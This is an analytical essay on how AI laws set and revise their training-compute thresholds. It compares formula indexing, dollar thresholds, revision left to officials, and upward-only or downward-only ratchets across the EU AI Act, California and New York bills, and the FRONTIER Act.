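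Developers can also use more compute when a model answers questions and less when they train it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites research suggesting that a developer who uses ten to a hundred times more compute in training can cut the compute needed for each answer about tenfold. A company just above the threshold could make the opposite trade by training a smaller model and running it longer on each question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that current thresholds don't capture this at all.

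An efficiency index captures some of the gains from extra computing on each question, but only by accident. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so those gains appear in the results as more efficient training. A commenter objected that this hides the cost of the extra computing. Scher replied that the cost is usually too small to matter for dangerous uses, citing research in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. This reply is fairly convincing for a law about catastrophic misuse, because someone planning a serious attack can probably afford a few thousand dollars. It is less convincing for tasks that require running many copies of a model for weeks.

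### How small a developer the threshold reaches

Indexing the threshold to algorithmic efficiency lowers it while compute gets cheaper, so the cost of reaching it falls for both reasons. This table starts from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, uses Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate that this much compute costs $70 million, and assumes that price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year.

| Source of the efficiency rate | Gain per year | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | Cost of a run at that threshold |
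|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 2.3 × 10^25 | $8 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 1.4 × 10^25 | $5 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1 million |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | $360,000 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | $140,000 |
| Scher, weighted average | 57-fold | 3.1 × 10^22 | $11,000 |

The highest threshold in the table is more than 700 times the lowest. At the highest, the law applies to a start-up with serious investors, while at the lowest it also applies to a graduate student with a research grant. The lowest threshold is well below 10^23 FLOP, which hundreds of models had already passed by 2025. If a student could train a dangerous model for $11,000, the public would have good reason to want some rule, but one that required every such student to report incidents and publish a risk framework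 would be nearly unenforceable.

*The Closing Window* (2026) accepts that thresholds must fall as dangerous models take less compute, but expects regulation based on compute to become infeasible at some point. One Nvidia A100 running at its full rated speed performs about 10^22 operations in a year. A threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to that level in four years if algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold each year, and in a little over eight years if it improved threefold.

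Real capability may not follow the formula that far, so a formula that is roughly right for two years could be badly wrong after eight. Ho and colleagues found no example in their 2024 data of a gain anywhere near 10,000-fold. They say their work gives no compelling evidence that developers can make extremely small models perform like much larger ones.

### A dollar threshold is also an index

Some drafters have tried to protect small developers by stating a threshold in money. This looks like a fixed number, but it moves in terms of compute:

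compute at the threshold = dollar limit ÷ price of one operation

At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the same amount buys about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and 4.1 × 10^27 in 2034. A threshold fixed at $100 million would then rise in FLOP without an official decision or a change to the text of the law.

This hidden index is much more predictable than one based on algorithmic efficiency. If price-performance improved only 1.3-fold a year, the figure for 2034 would be about 2 × 10^27. The uncertainty is therefore roughly twofold after ten years, compared with more than eightfold after two years for the efficiency-based index. The threshold could also fall temporarily, since a chip shortage that doubled rental prices would halve the compute that $100 million buys.

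A threshold fixed at $100 million in training cost could exempt increasingly capable models. Over two years, the compute that $100 million buys doubles. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, each operation also becomes eight times as effective. A company could then stay just under the limit and train a model with about 16 times the effective compute that the limit originally allowed.

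### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used both approaches at different times. Mowshowitz quotes the change in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. An earlier version covered a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, or one whose expected capabilities were similar to what 10^26 FLOP would have produced in 2024. The second condition was a test of effective compute, though it didn't use the term. It fixed the standard at a 2024 level of capability, so as methods improved it would have covered models trained with fewer operations, without any agency calculating an index.

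Legislators replaced that condition with a requirement that training a covered model also cost more than $100 million. The developer would assess the cost using average market prices for cloud computing. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the campaign for the bill, assures start-ups that the rules apply only to models costing more than that. With this amendment, the threshold would rise as chips got cheaper instead of falling as algorithms improved.

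The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have adjusted its $100 million figure for inflation every year from 1 January 2026, rounding it to the nearest $100. That rounding is far more precise than an estimate Harned quotes from Anthropic's Jack Clark, that a 10^26 run would cost anywhere from $70 million to $100 million.

The adjustment would have made the threshold rise faster when measured in compute. If consumer prices rose 3 percent in a year and price-performance improved 1.4-fold, the threshold would rise 44 percent. That suits a rule meant to exempt companies of a given inflation-adjusted size, but not one meant to catch dangerous models.

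From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure each year, subject to approval by a new board. If the agency had failed to act by then, the original definition would have stayed in force until it did. But Inside Global Tech notes that the agency had no power over the dollar figure. The agency could have narrowed the law by raising the compute figure far enough, while its power to lower that figure would have been nearly useless. A model had to exceed both figures to be covered, and at Heim and Koessler's price a run of 10^26 already cost less than $100 million. Lowering the compute figure to 10^25, a run costing about $7 million, would therefore have covered no additional models.

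The bill's fine-tuning rule shows how the binding threshold can change over time. The rule covered a developer who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. At 2024 prices, that much compute cost about $21 million, so coverage depended on the compute threshold. After a little over two years of falling prices, the cost would have dropped to $10 million, and coverage would have depended on the cost threshold from then on.

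### New York's dropped cost test

New York's original RAISE Act, like SB 1047, covered models that exceeded both the 10^26 compute threshold and the $100 million cost threshold. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. Cooley explains that a company counted as a large developer if its compute spending on frontier models exceeded $100 million altogether, with over $5 million of that going to one model.

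If prices have followed the earlier trend, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $36 million in 2026, and $100 million buys about 2.8 × 10^26. The original act would not have covered a model between those two sizes unless it was distilled from a covered one. Nesov's guess for Anthropic's Fable 5.0, 3 × 10^26, is so close to the upper figure that the model's legal status could have depended on which estimate of cloud prices the company used. The compute needed to meet the $5 million test for distilled models would also have doubled, from about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024 to 1.4 × 10^25 in 2026.

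The March 2026 amendment dropped these cost tests. As Davis Polk describes it, the final definition of a frontier model depends only on compute, so the price of cloud computing no longer affects which models the law covers. A company with little revenue that trains a 10^26 model for $36 million now has the lighter duties, whereas the original act would not have covered it. The amendment also removed the distillation rule, so a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is now outside the definition, however much it cost.

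## Leaving revision to officials

None of the four laws in force adjusts its compute threshold by formula, so a threshold will change only if officials or legislators decide to change it. Drafters have worded the task of revision very differently, from a duty to amend the number to a duty to write a report about it.

### How laws assign the task

The EU AI Act has the strongest wording. Under Article 51(3) as enacted, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary". A delegated act lets the Commission change certain details of a law without sending a new law through the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that to six.

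The word "shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission to judge when the duty arises. The article sets no date for a review and doesn't oblige the Commission to explain why it has left a threshold unchanged. The FTC, by contrast, has to publish new merger thresholds by 31 January every year.

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of October 2023 was vaguer. It told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting "and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis". A chart of the order's tasks by the law firm Brownstein shows that the department had 90 days to start requiring reports, but lists the deadline for defining the conditions as "Unspecified". The department could have raised or lowered the threshold, and Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted that the order might therefore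 come to cover more models.

More than ten months after the order, the Commerce Department issued its only proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), the proposal kept the order's placeholder threshold for models and changed only the threshold for computing clusters, raising the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which also ended the instruction to update the thresholds.

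Under California's SB 53, only the Legislature can change the compute threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update the law's main definitions. The definition of "frontier model" is meant to cover models at the frontier of AI development, so the department has a fixed aim to follow when it recommends updates. The department must also consider whether developers can work out in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. California laws ordinarily take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so a recommendation made at the start of 2027 would probably not change the threshold before 2028.

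A bill introduced in the US Senate in December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have asked for even less. The Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress recommended changes, "if any", to the 10^26 definition at least every two years. The recommendations had to reflect how far models could create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, which gave the secretary a clear target. The bill also regulated data centres able to perform 10^20 operations per second but, apparently through an oversight, did not require anyone to review that number. It did not become law.

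New York and Illinois appear to do the least to provide for updates. The Center for Data Innovation compared the four laws in August 2026 and described updating provisions for the EU and California but none for these two states. When New York changed its definition in March 2026, legislators had to pass an amendment.

### The European record

The EU is the best test of official revision because the Commission has had the duty and the power to act since August 2024, and many people have asked it to.

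In a paper dated 20 January 2025, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August that year, when the duties for developers would start to apply. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the request was part of France's ideas for simplifying EU rules. They also noted that the French economy ministry was trying to promote AI start-ups such as Mistral AI.

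By the summer Germany was pressing too. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that both governments wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. The Commission was due to brief member states on its plans at a European AI Board meeting on 18 September. It preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

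The duties took effect in August 2025 with the threshold unchanged. In October the Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study it had commissioned from outside experts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They wanted it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and thought 10^25 covered too many, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position. It also isn't fully independent of the earlier research, since Lennart Heim co-wrote both this study and the 2024 paper with Koessler.

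A decision on the compute threshold looked likely in early 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models came first on the list, however. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months.

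Legislators then could have changed the number themselves while amending the AI Act, but they didn't. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends no articles between 50 and 56, so it leaves Article 51, which sets the threshold, unchanged. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. Six days later, the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for AI models, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), with the threshold still at 10^25.

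More than 22 months have passed since the French paper. In January 2025 the EU threshold was a fifth of the compute used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then the largest run on Epoch AI's list. It is now a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated compute and a hundredth of Greenblatt's guess for Mythos. Officials have a poor record of making the threshold reflect the state of the art, as the law directs.

It is less clear that the EU has ended up with a worse threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier of capability, turned out to have taken less than 10^26 FLOP. If the Commission had followed its experts' recommendation in 2025, those models would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission would have had to bring them under the systemic-risk rules by other means. The recommendation was sensible given the evidence at the time but looked doubtful 14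 months later. The Commission was probably lucky, since it could hardly have known Anthropic's figures in 2025.

### What officials can take into account

Officials can respond to anything they learn, while a formula responds only to the quantities its drafters put into it. This difference matters most when officials learn something about risk. Erben and colleagues suggest that if tests of the covered models consistently find little danger, the threshold is probably too low and should rise. Serious findings would be a reason to keep the models covered. A threshold pegged to the largest training run moves by the same amount whatever the tests find. None of the formulas in the previous sections would have responded to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face either. An official could at least ask how much compute went into the models involved and whether the threshold ought to have covered them.

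Defences against misuse, whose improvement can justify a higher threshold, are another example. Nobody publishes an index of their strength the way the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes figures for GNP. A drafter who wanted to include them in a formula would have to guess years in advance how fast they would change. Officials would have to guess too, but they could revise their guesses. The weakness of leaving revision to officials is that a developer that wants a higher threshold can always claim that defences have improved, which is hard to demonstrate.

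Officials can also correct errors in the measure itself. Developers can estimate training compute either from the hardware they used or from the size of the model and its training data. In 23 cases that Erben and colleagues examined, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A model could therefore be below the American threshold by one method, at 8 × 10^25, and above it by the other, at 1.1 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean, which here is about 9.4 × 10^25, just below the threshold. A law could set that rule in advance, but a regulator who keeps finding large gaps between the two estimates might want to change it.

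A bigger problem arises if compute stops predicting capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent roughly 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, and got unusually large gains in reasoning from it. Erben and three colleagues admit that a year earlier they would not have expected such a shift, and would probably have made different recommendations. This is a strong argument for relying on judgment, because a formula they drafted then would probably have contained assumptions they no longer held a year later.

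The study also describes a case in which no compute threshold would work well. Developers might stop training ever-larger base models and instead use small amounts of compute to improve existing ones. A pegged threshold would then stay the same while capability rose, and lowering it enough to catch the improved models would also cover many harmless ones. The study found no sign of this happening in 2025. If it did happen, officials would need the power to replace the measure, because changing only the number would help little.

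Officials need good information to exercise judgment, however, and regulators have had very little. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 models to 2,007. Such wide ranges are of little use to an official who wants to cover the top 10 or 20 models. Efficiency is just as hard to measure, because experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues cost too much at the scale of the largest runs. The study raises the question of whether enforcement authorities could pay for some targeted experiments of this kind. These would be worth funding even if a formula set the threshold, because the formula would need the same figures.

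### What waiting does to the threshold

Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. If nobody changes the threshold, its size relative to the largest run shrinks by

4^(years without a decision)

After two years the factor is 16, so a threshold that began at a tenth of the largest run is now a 160th of the largest run at that point. The table compares this with the effect on a threshold meant to hold capability constant, assuming, as in the earlier example, that algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

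| Time without a decision | If the law tracks the largest runs, the threshold is too low by a factor of | If the law tracks capability, the threshold is too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 4 | 3 |
| 2 years | 16 | 9 |
| 3 years | 64 | 27 |

If officials fail to update a threshold meant to follow the frontier, the law covers too many models, which wastes effort but leaves out few dangerous ones. A threshold meant to catch a given capability will instead miss dangerous models if it isn't updated. Legislators who care mainly about capability therefore have more reason to worry that regulators won't act.

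Covering too many models is still a drawback. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and 77 at the end of 2026. If the Commission had built an office to supervise two dozen models, it would now have more than three times as many to supervise, though some of these will never be on the European market.

Revision takes time even when the regulator acts promptly. Parliament and Council have three months to object to a delegated act, during which the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 1.4. If either institution extends the period to six months, that compute doubles, and if this happened every time, each twice-yearly revision would take effect just as the next was ready. Both institutions can shorten the wait by telling the Commission early that they won't object, but they are least likely to do so when a change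 is contested.

Developers want notice of changes as well. Erben and colleagues say that a training run typically takes two to six months, and a company that starts one under the old threshold will not want the threshold to change halfway through. They suggest that regulators set each threshold to allow for growth over the next review period, which means a doubling if the period is six months. Regulators could also publish non-binding projections of future thresholds.

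Such projections can easily go wrong. xAI released Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in July 2025. Fourfold growth a year from there would have put the largest run at about 3.5 × 10^27 by December 2026. Greenblatt's guess for Mythos is less than a third of that, although somebody may have trained a larger model without releasing it. A threshold set in advance at a tenth of the projected figure would have been 3.5 × 10^26, higher than Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0. The study's recommendation to keep these projections non-binding seems wise.

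### Lobbying and inaction

Each revision gives interested parties another chance to influence the threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for a faster delegated act to raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before August 2025. It also asked the EU to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data and to give developers a grace period. All three changes would have eased the regulatory burden on developers.

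A self-interested argument can still be correct, and the Joint Research Centre's experts arrived at the same figure. But the governments and lobbyists described here pushed for a higher threshold, and the French and German governments did so to help their own companies. An official under that pressure would find it much easier to raise the threshold than to lower it. In the United States there has also been pressure for a lower threshold. Anthropic, whose own commercial position was at stake, asked Congress for 10^25.

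Developers can also influence a review without asking for anything. Erben and colleagues warn that companies may time their projects around scheduled reviews, or disclose information when it suits them. For example, a company with a very large unreleased model could announce it a month before the review to persuade officials that the frontier had moved. Erben and colleagues find the same weakness in formulas pegged to the largest run. Under a formula, however, the company has to carry out the run or falsely report one. Officials may respond to an impression, but they can also discount an announcement they find suspicious, which a formula can't do.

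Companies will also lobby legislators over a formula's starting number, growth measure and rounding. But once the formula is law, they have to persuade a legislature to reopen it, whereas with twice-yearly reviews they can try again in six months.

Inaction seems to me a more serious problem than lobbying, because every clause described here leaves the old number in force until somebody acts.

The merger threshold stayed at $15 million from 1976 to 2001 for the same reason. Doing nothing is also the safest course for an individual official, who gets little blame for leaving an existing number in place. If the Commission raises the threshold and a newly exempt model then causes an accident, people will blame the officials responsible for the change. If it lowers the threshold, start-ups and their governments will complain at once. The Commission's staff also had to write enforcement procedures.

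### Proposals for easier updating

Experts who advise legislators on thresholds tend to want numbers that are easy to change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at Governor Newsom's request, advised policymakers to create ways to update threshold values and to replace the measure itself if it stops working. SB 53, which Newsom signed a few months later, adopted a weaker version of this advice by letting the Department of Technology recommend both kinds of change but not make them.

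The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that an agency can usually amend its own regulation faster than a legislature can amend a statute. A drafter who expects frequent changes therefore has good reason to put the threshold in a regulation. The institute cautions that even agencies face legal obstacles to rapid updating, including recent US court decisions that give them less room to interpret their powers.

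The Center for Data Innovation would go further and have one federal body maintain the whole definition. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to develop a "dynamic definition" in consultation with the private sector, along with a process for updating it regularly. The definition would be based on capabilities relevant to the risks that these laws address. A single definition would also stop state and federal laws from diverging further, though it might not do the same for foreign laws.

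The proposal gives the work to people who could follow the evidence, and it names a target, which most laws do not. But under a definition based on capabilities alone, a developer might not learn that it had duties until the model existed, too late for any duty to protect the training run. The centre could avoid this by translating the capabilities into a compute figure and revising that figure as methods improve. Like Biden's order, the proposal uses the word "regularly" and makes the same department responsible.

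Erben and colleagues also lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. They think staff who follow the field all year will notice trends that an occasional committee would miss, and will build expertise that regulators in other countries can draw on. They accept that developers would face more uncertainty, which a minimum period between changes could reduce. An emergency procedure could deal with sudden breakthroughs.

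The EU already has something close to such a body in the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The office contributed to the experts' study, yet the threshold did not change, which suggests that lack of expertise was not the main obstacle. Article 51(3) would be stronger if it required the Commission to publish a decision with reasons by a fixed date each year, even if it decided to change nothing. A badly reasoned decision could still leave the threshold in the wrong place, but developers, governments and the public would know that the Commission had made a decision and could challenge its reasons.

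## Choosing whether the threshold may rise, fall or both

A law may let officials move a threshold in only one direction. The most prominent federal AI bill of 2026 would let them raise the threshold but not lower it. Some researchers who want to stop the development of more powerful AI have proposed a limit on training compute that falls as algorithms improve.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with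 more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" them, but the clause does not allow a reduction below the figures in the bill. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* likewise describes a power to "increase, by rule," the thresholds.

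The purpose test that goes with this power could support either raising or lowering the threshold. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leaves out the others. The factors to consider include algorithmic efficiency, hardware efficiency, training costs and inflation. Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill doesn't permit that, even though it requires the Under Secretary to consider algorithmic efficiency. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an agency's definition generally can't override one in a statute, so the department's general power to write regulations probably wouldn't let it lower the threshold either.

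At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the decision with reasons. This improves on the EU's clause, which has no such deadline and no duty to explain inaction. But the review could not lower the threshold. Suppose the bill became law at the start of 2027 and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. By the first deadline, two years later, a threshold meant to hold capability constant should have fallen to 1.1 × 10^25, but the Under Secretary could not set it below 10^26, nine times that figure.

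A model below the threshold would avoid both the bill's paperwork and the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model under the bill's definition, however dangerous it is. States might not be able to regulate these models either, because the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. If courts applied that ban to models below the federal threshold, neither level of government could impose those duties on their developers.

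### From two-way advice to a one-way power

The same two sponsors had released a broader discussion draft in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). From 2028, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have sent Congress yearly recommendations for updating the definition of a frontier model. The director could have recommended a higher or lower threshold, but the draft gave the director no express power to make the change. The section containing the main duties tied to the definition would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, which would have given legislators a reason to reconsider the threshold.

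The July bill gives officials more power than the June draft but lets them move the threshold in only one direction. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but calls this a weakness. King points out that better algorithms might let the leading developer match older models with less compute, or use less than its competitors. That developer's models could then fall below the threshold while still being the most advanced. King wants Congress to allow changes in both directions at a minimum, and would prefer that the law also cover any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous capability. An overly high compute threshold would then do less harm, because the law could still cover models below it.

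The Canary Institute goes further in *Congress moves at tech pace*. It planned to send the sponsors comments that included a proposal to reverse the power, so that officials could lower the compute threshold but not raise it.

The upward-only power is in the bill's July text, and the sponsors may yet change or drop it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to consider amendments in September. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. A week later, Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, described the House and Senate proposals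 as stuck while committees argued over who should lead.

### Ceilings that fall

The best-known proposal for a falling limit comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. In a 2023 article in *Time*, he called for a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI system. Governments would lower it over time to compensate for more efficient training algorithms, and would make no exception for themselves or their militaries.

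Researchers at MIRI developed the idea into a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. As algorithms improved, these limits would have to fall to keep the same capabilities out of reach.

Compute ceilings might have to fall very quickly. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's rough guess, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^22 in two years, about what one A100 chip can perform in a year. Inspectors would then have to watch very small groups of chips. The MIRI draft tries to slow this process by also restricting research that would make training more efficient. Ordinary AI laws have no such provision, so they must accept whatever pace researchers set.

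These proposals would forbid training above the limit, whereas the thresholds in current laws only trigger duties. If officials set the number too low, a ban stops harmless research, while a reporting duty produces unnecessary reports. A legislature can therefore accept a downward-only rule more easily for reporting duties than for a ban.

### A ratchet that courts have enforced

American law has a well-tested one-way rule for household appliances. Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, the Department of Energy sets minimum efficiency standards for products such as refrigerators and air conditioners. It may tighten a standard if the change is technologically feasible and economically justified, but since 1987 it has not been allowed to loosen one.

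In January 2001, under the outgoing Clinton administration, the department published a rule raising the minimum efficiency rating for central air conditioners from 10 to 13. The rating compares cooling with the electricity used over a season. The Bush administration delayed the rule and in 2002 replaced it with a standard of 12. This was still stricter than the standard of 10 then in force, and manufacturers would not have had to meet the standard of 13 until 2006.

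The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued along with several states and consumer groups. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled that the ban on weakening a standard applied as soon as the department published the standard. The department therefore could not go back to 12, and the standard of 13 took effect in 2006. This was a strong test of a ratchet because a new administration wanted a weaker rule and the court stopped it.

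Because the ratchet takes effect at publication, errors have to be corrected and political fights fought before then. In 2016 the department began posting finished standards for 45 days before publishing them, so that the public could point out errors in time to fix them. It posted four standards that December, including one for portable air conditioners. The next administration avoided the ratchet by not publishing them, until another appeals court ordered it to in 2019. A developer who opposed a downward-only compute rule would have the same reason to fight each reduction before it became final.

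Officials can also weaken a limit without changing the number. In 1992 Congress limited showerheads to 2.5 gallons of water a minute. In 2020 the Energy Department redefined "showerhead" so that the limit applied separately to each nozzle on a fitting. It reversed the change a year later, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to rescind that reversal. Regulators could weaken a compute threshold in a similar way. If half of a model's training compute goes into reinforcement learning, a regulator who stops counting that stage in effect doubles the threshold for that model. A ratchet on the number therefore needs a fixed rule for counting operations. The FRONTIER Act puts its counting rule in the statute, where the Under Secretary can't easily change it.

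A rule that efficiency standards can only tighten suits appliances unusually well, because engineers don't forget how to build efficient ones. Developers don't forget better training methods either, which supports a compute threshold that can only fall. But the right threshold also depends on how well society can defend itself and on what officials learn about the models' actual dangers. Either could justify raising the threshold later, even if algorithms never get worse.

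### How a ratchet locks in errors

An upward-only rule can cause problems even when the threshold is pegged to a quantity that never falls. For example, a threshold might be set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. That record can never get smaller, but the regulator relies on an estimate of it, which may later be revised down. An upward-only rule would then prevent the threshold from being lowered to match.

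Suppose the largest run stays at 5 × 10^26 FLOP for four years, so the correct threshold is always 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator's estimates of its size in those four years are 5, 8, 4 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows the resulting thresholds, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Year | Two-way | Upward-only | Downward-only | Two-way, but never below the starting figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
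| 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The two-way threshold ends at 6 × 10^25, which is 20 percent too high. The upward-only threshold stays at 8 × 10^25, which is 60 percent too high, because of one bad estimate in the second year. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations is then exempt, although the regulator's latest estimate implies that the law should cover it. A downward-only threshold has the opposite problem because it stays at the lowest estimate.

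More measurement makes this worse, because an upward-only rule always keeps the highest estimate so far. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be double or half the true value and the errors are independent. The chance that an upward-only threshold is stuck at double the correct level is then

1 − (1/2)^(number of estimates)

After four estimates, the chance is about 94 percent. With a two-way rule, the chance is 50 percent each year, and the next estimate can correct the error. Errors of this size are realistic, since Epoch AI's estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

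Setting the threshold too high is a temporary problem when training compute grows quickly. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year, the correct threshold overtakes one set 60 percent too high in less than four months. The error persists when growth stalls, as it did among the models released in 2024.

A threshold that follows algorithmic efficiency and can only fall recovers from an error in the same way, but more slowly. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year, but in the first year officials use the 57-fold figure from Scher's weighted average. They lower a 10^26 threshold to about 1.8 × 10^24, when the correct figure is 1.7 × 10^25. The correct figure takes another 15 months to fall to the level they chose. In the meantime, the law covers many small developers by mistake, and officials can't raise the threshold to release them.

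A threshold that can move only against the trend never recovers in this way. An upward-only threshold meant to hold capability constant becomes more wrong each year as algorithms improve, and so does a downward-only threshold meant to follow the largest training runs as those runs grow.

Under the milder upward-only rule in the table's last column, officials can reverse an earlier increase but can't go below the starting figure. The FRONTIER Act might work this way. A federal agency can usually repeal its own regulations, and the Under Secretary's duty to set the best level suggests that an excessive increase should be reversible. But the clause grants only a power to increase the threshold, and the two-yearly review covers only increases. A court could reasonably read it either way. The sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence letting the Under Secretary return the threshold to any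 figure at or above 10^26.

### Small firms and the agency's reach

An upward-only rule prevents officials from suddenly bringing a developer under the law by lowering the threshold. This fits the sponsors' stated aim. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), cosponsor Scott Franklin described the targets as a handful of frontier companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem".

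On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, lowering the threshold tenfold from 10^26 at the end of 2026 would cover about 53 more models, though some would belong to companies that the law already covers and others to developers outside the United States. On the earlier price trend, training a model with 3.3 × 10^25 operations costs only about $12 million in 2026. A start-up that has just raised that much might have no staff for regulatory work.

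Still, the tiers in the FRONTIER Act already protect small firms from the most expensive duties. If the Under Secretary could lower the compute threshold to 3.3 × 10^25, a start-up newly above it would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. It wouldn't need an audit until it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and earned more than $50 million. The promise not to lower the threshold therefore saves small companies relatively little, and it also exempts capable models made by much richer companies. Anthropic, which earns billions of dollars, could train a frontier model below 10^26 and owe no transparency report on it under the bill.

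Some legislators also want to limit how far an agency can extend its own authority. Under an upward-only rule, only Congress can bring more models under the law, so companies and voters know whom to hold responsible. This is a respectable reason for the rule, even if the threshold were to drift from the level that best fits the risk.

However, the rule limits the agency in only one direction. The dollar tiers apply only to companies that have trained a model above the compute threshold, so a high enough threshold would exempt every company. A threshold of 10^28 FLOP would exclude every publicly known model, including Anthropic's Mythos, which Greenblatt guesses took around 10^27 FLOP to train. A court would probably find that such an increase failed the purpose test. An increase to 3 × 10^26 would be much harder to challenge, because nobody has shown at what level of compute catastrophic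 risk begins.

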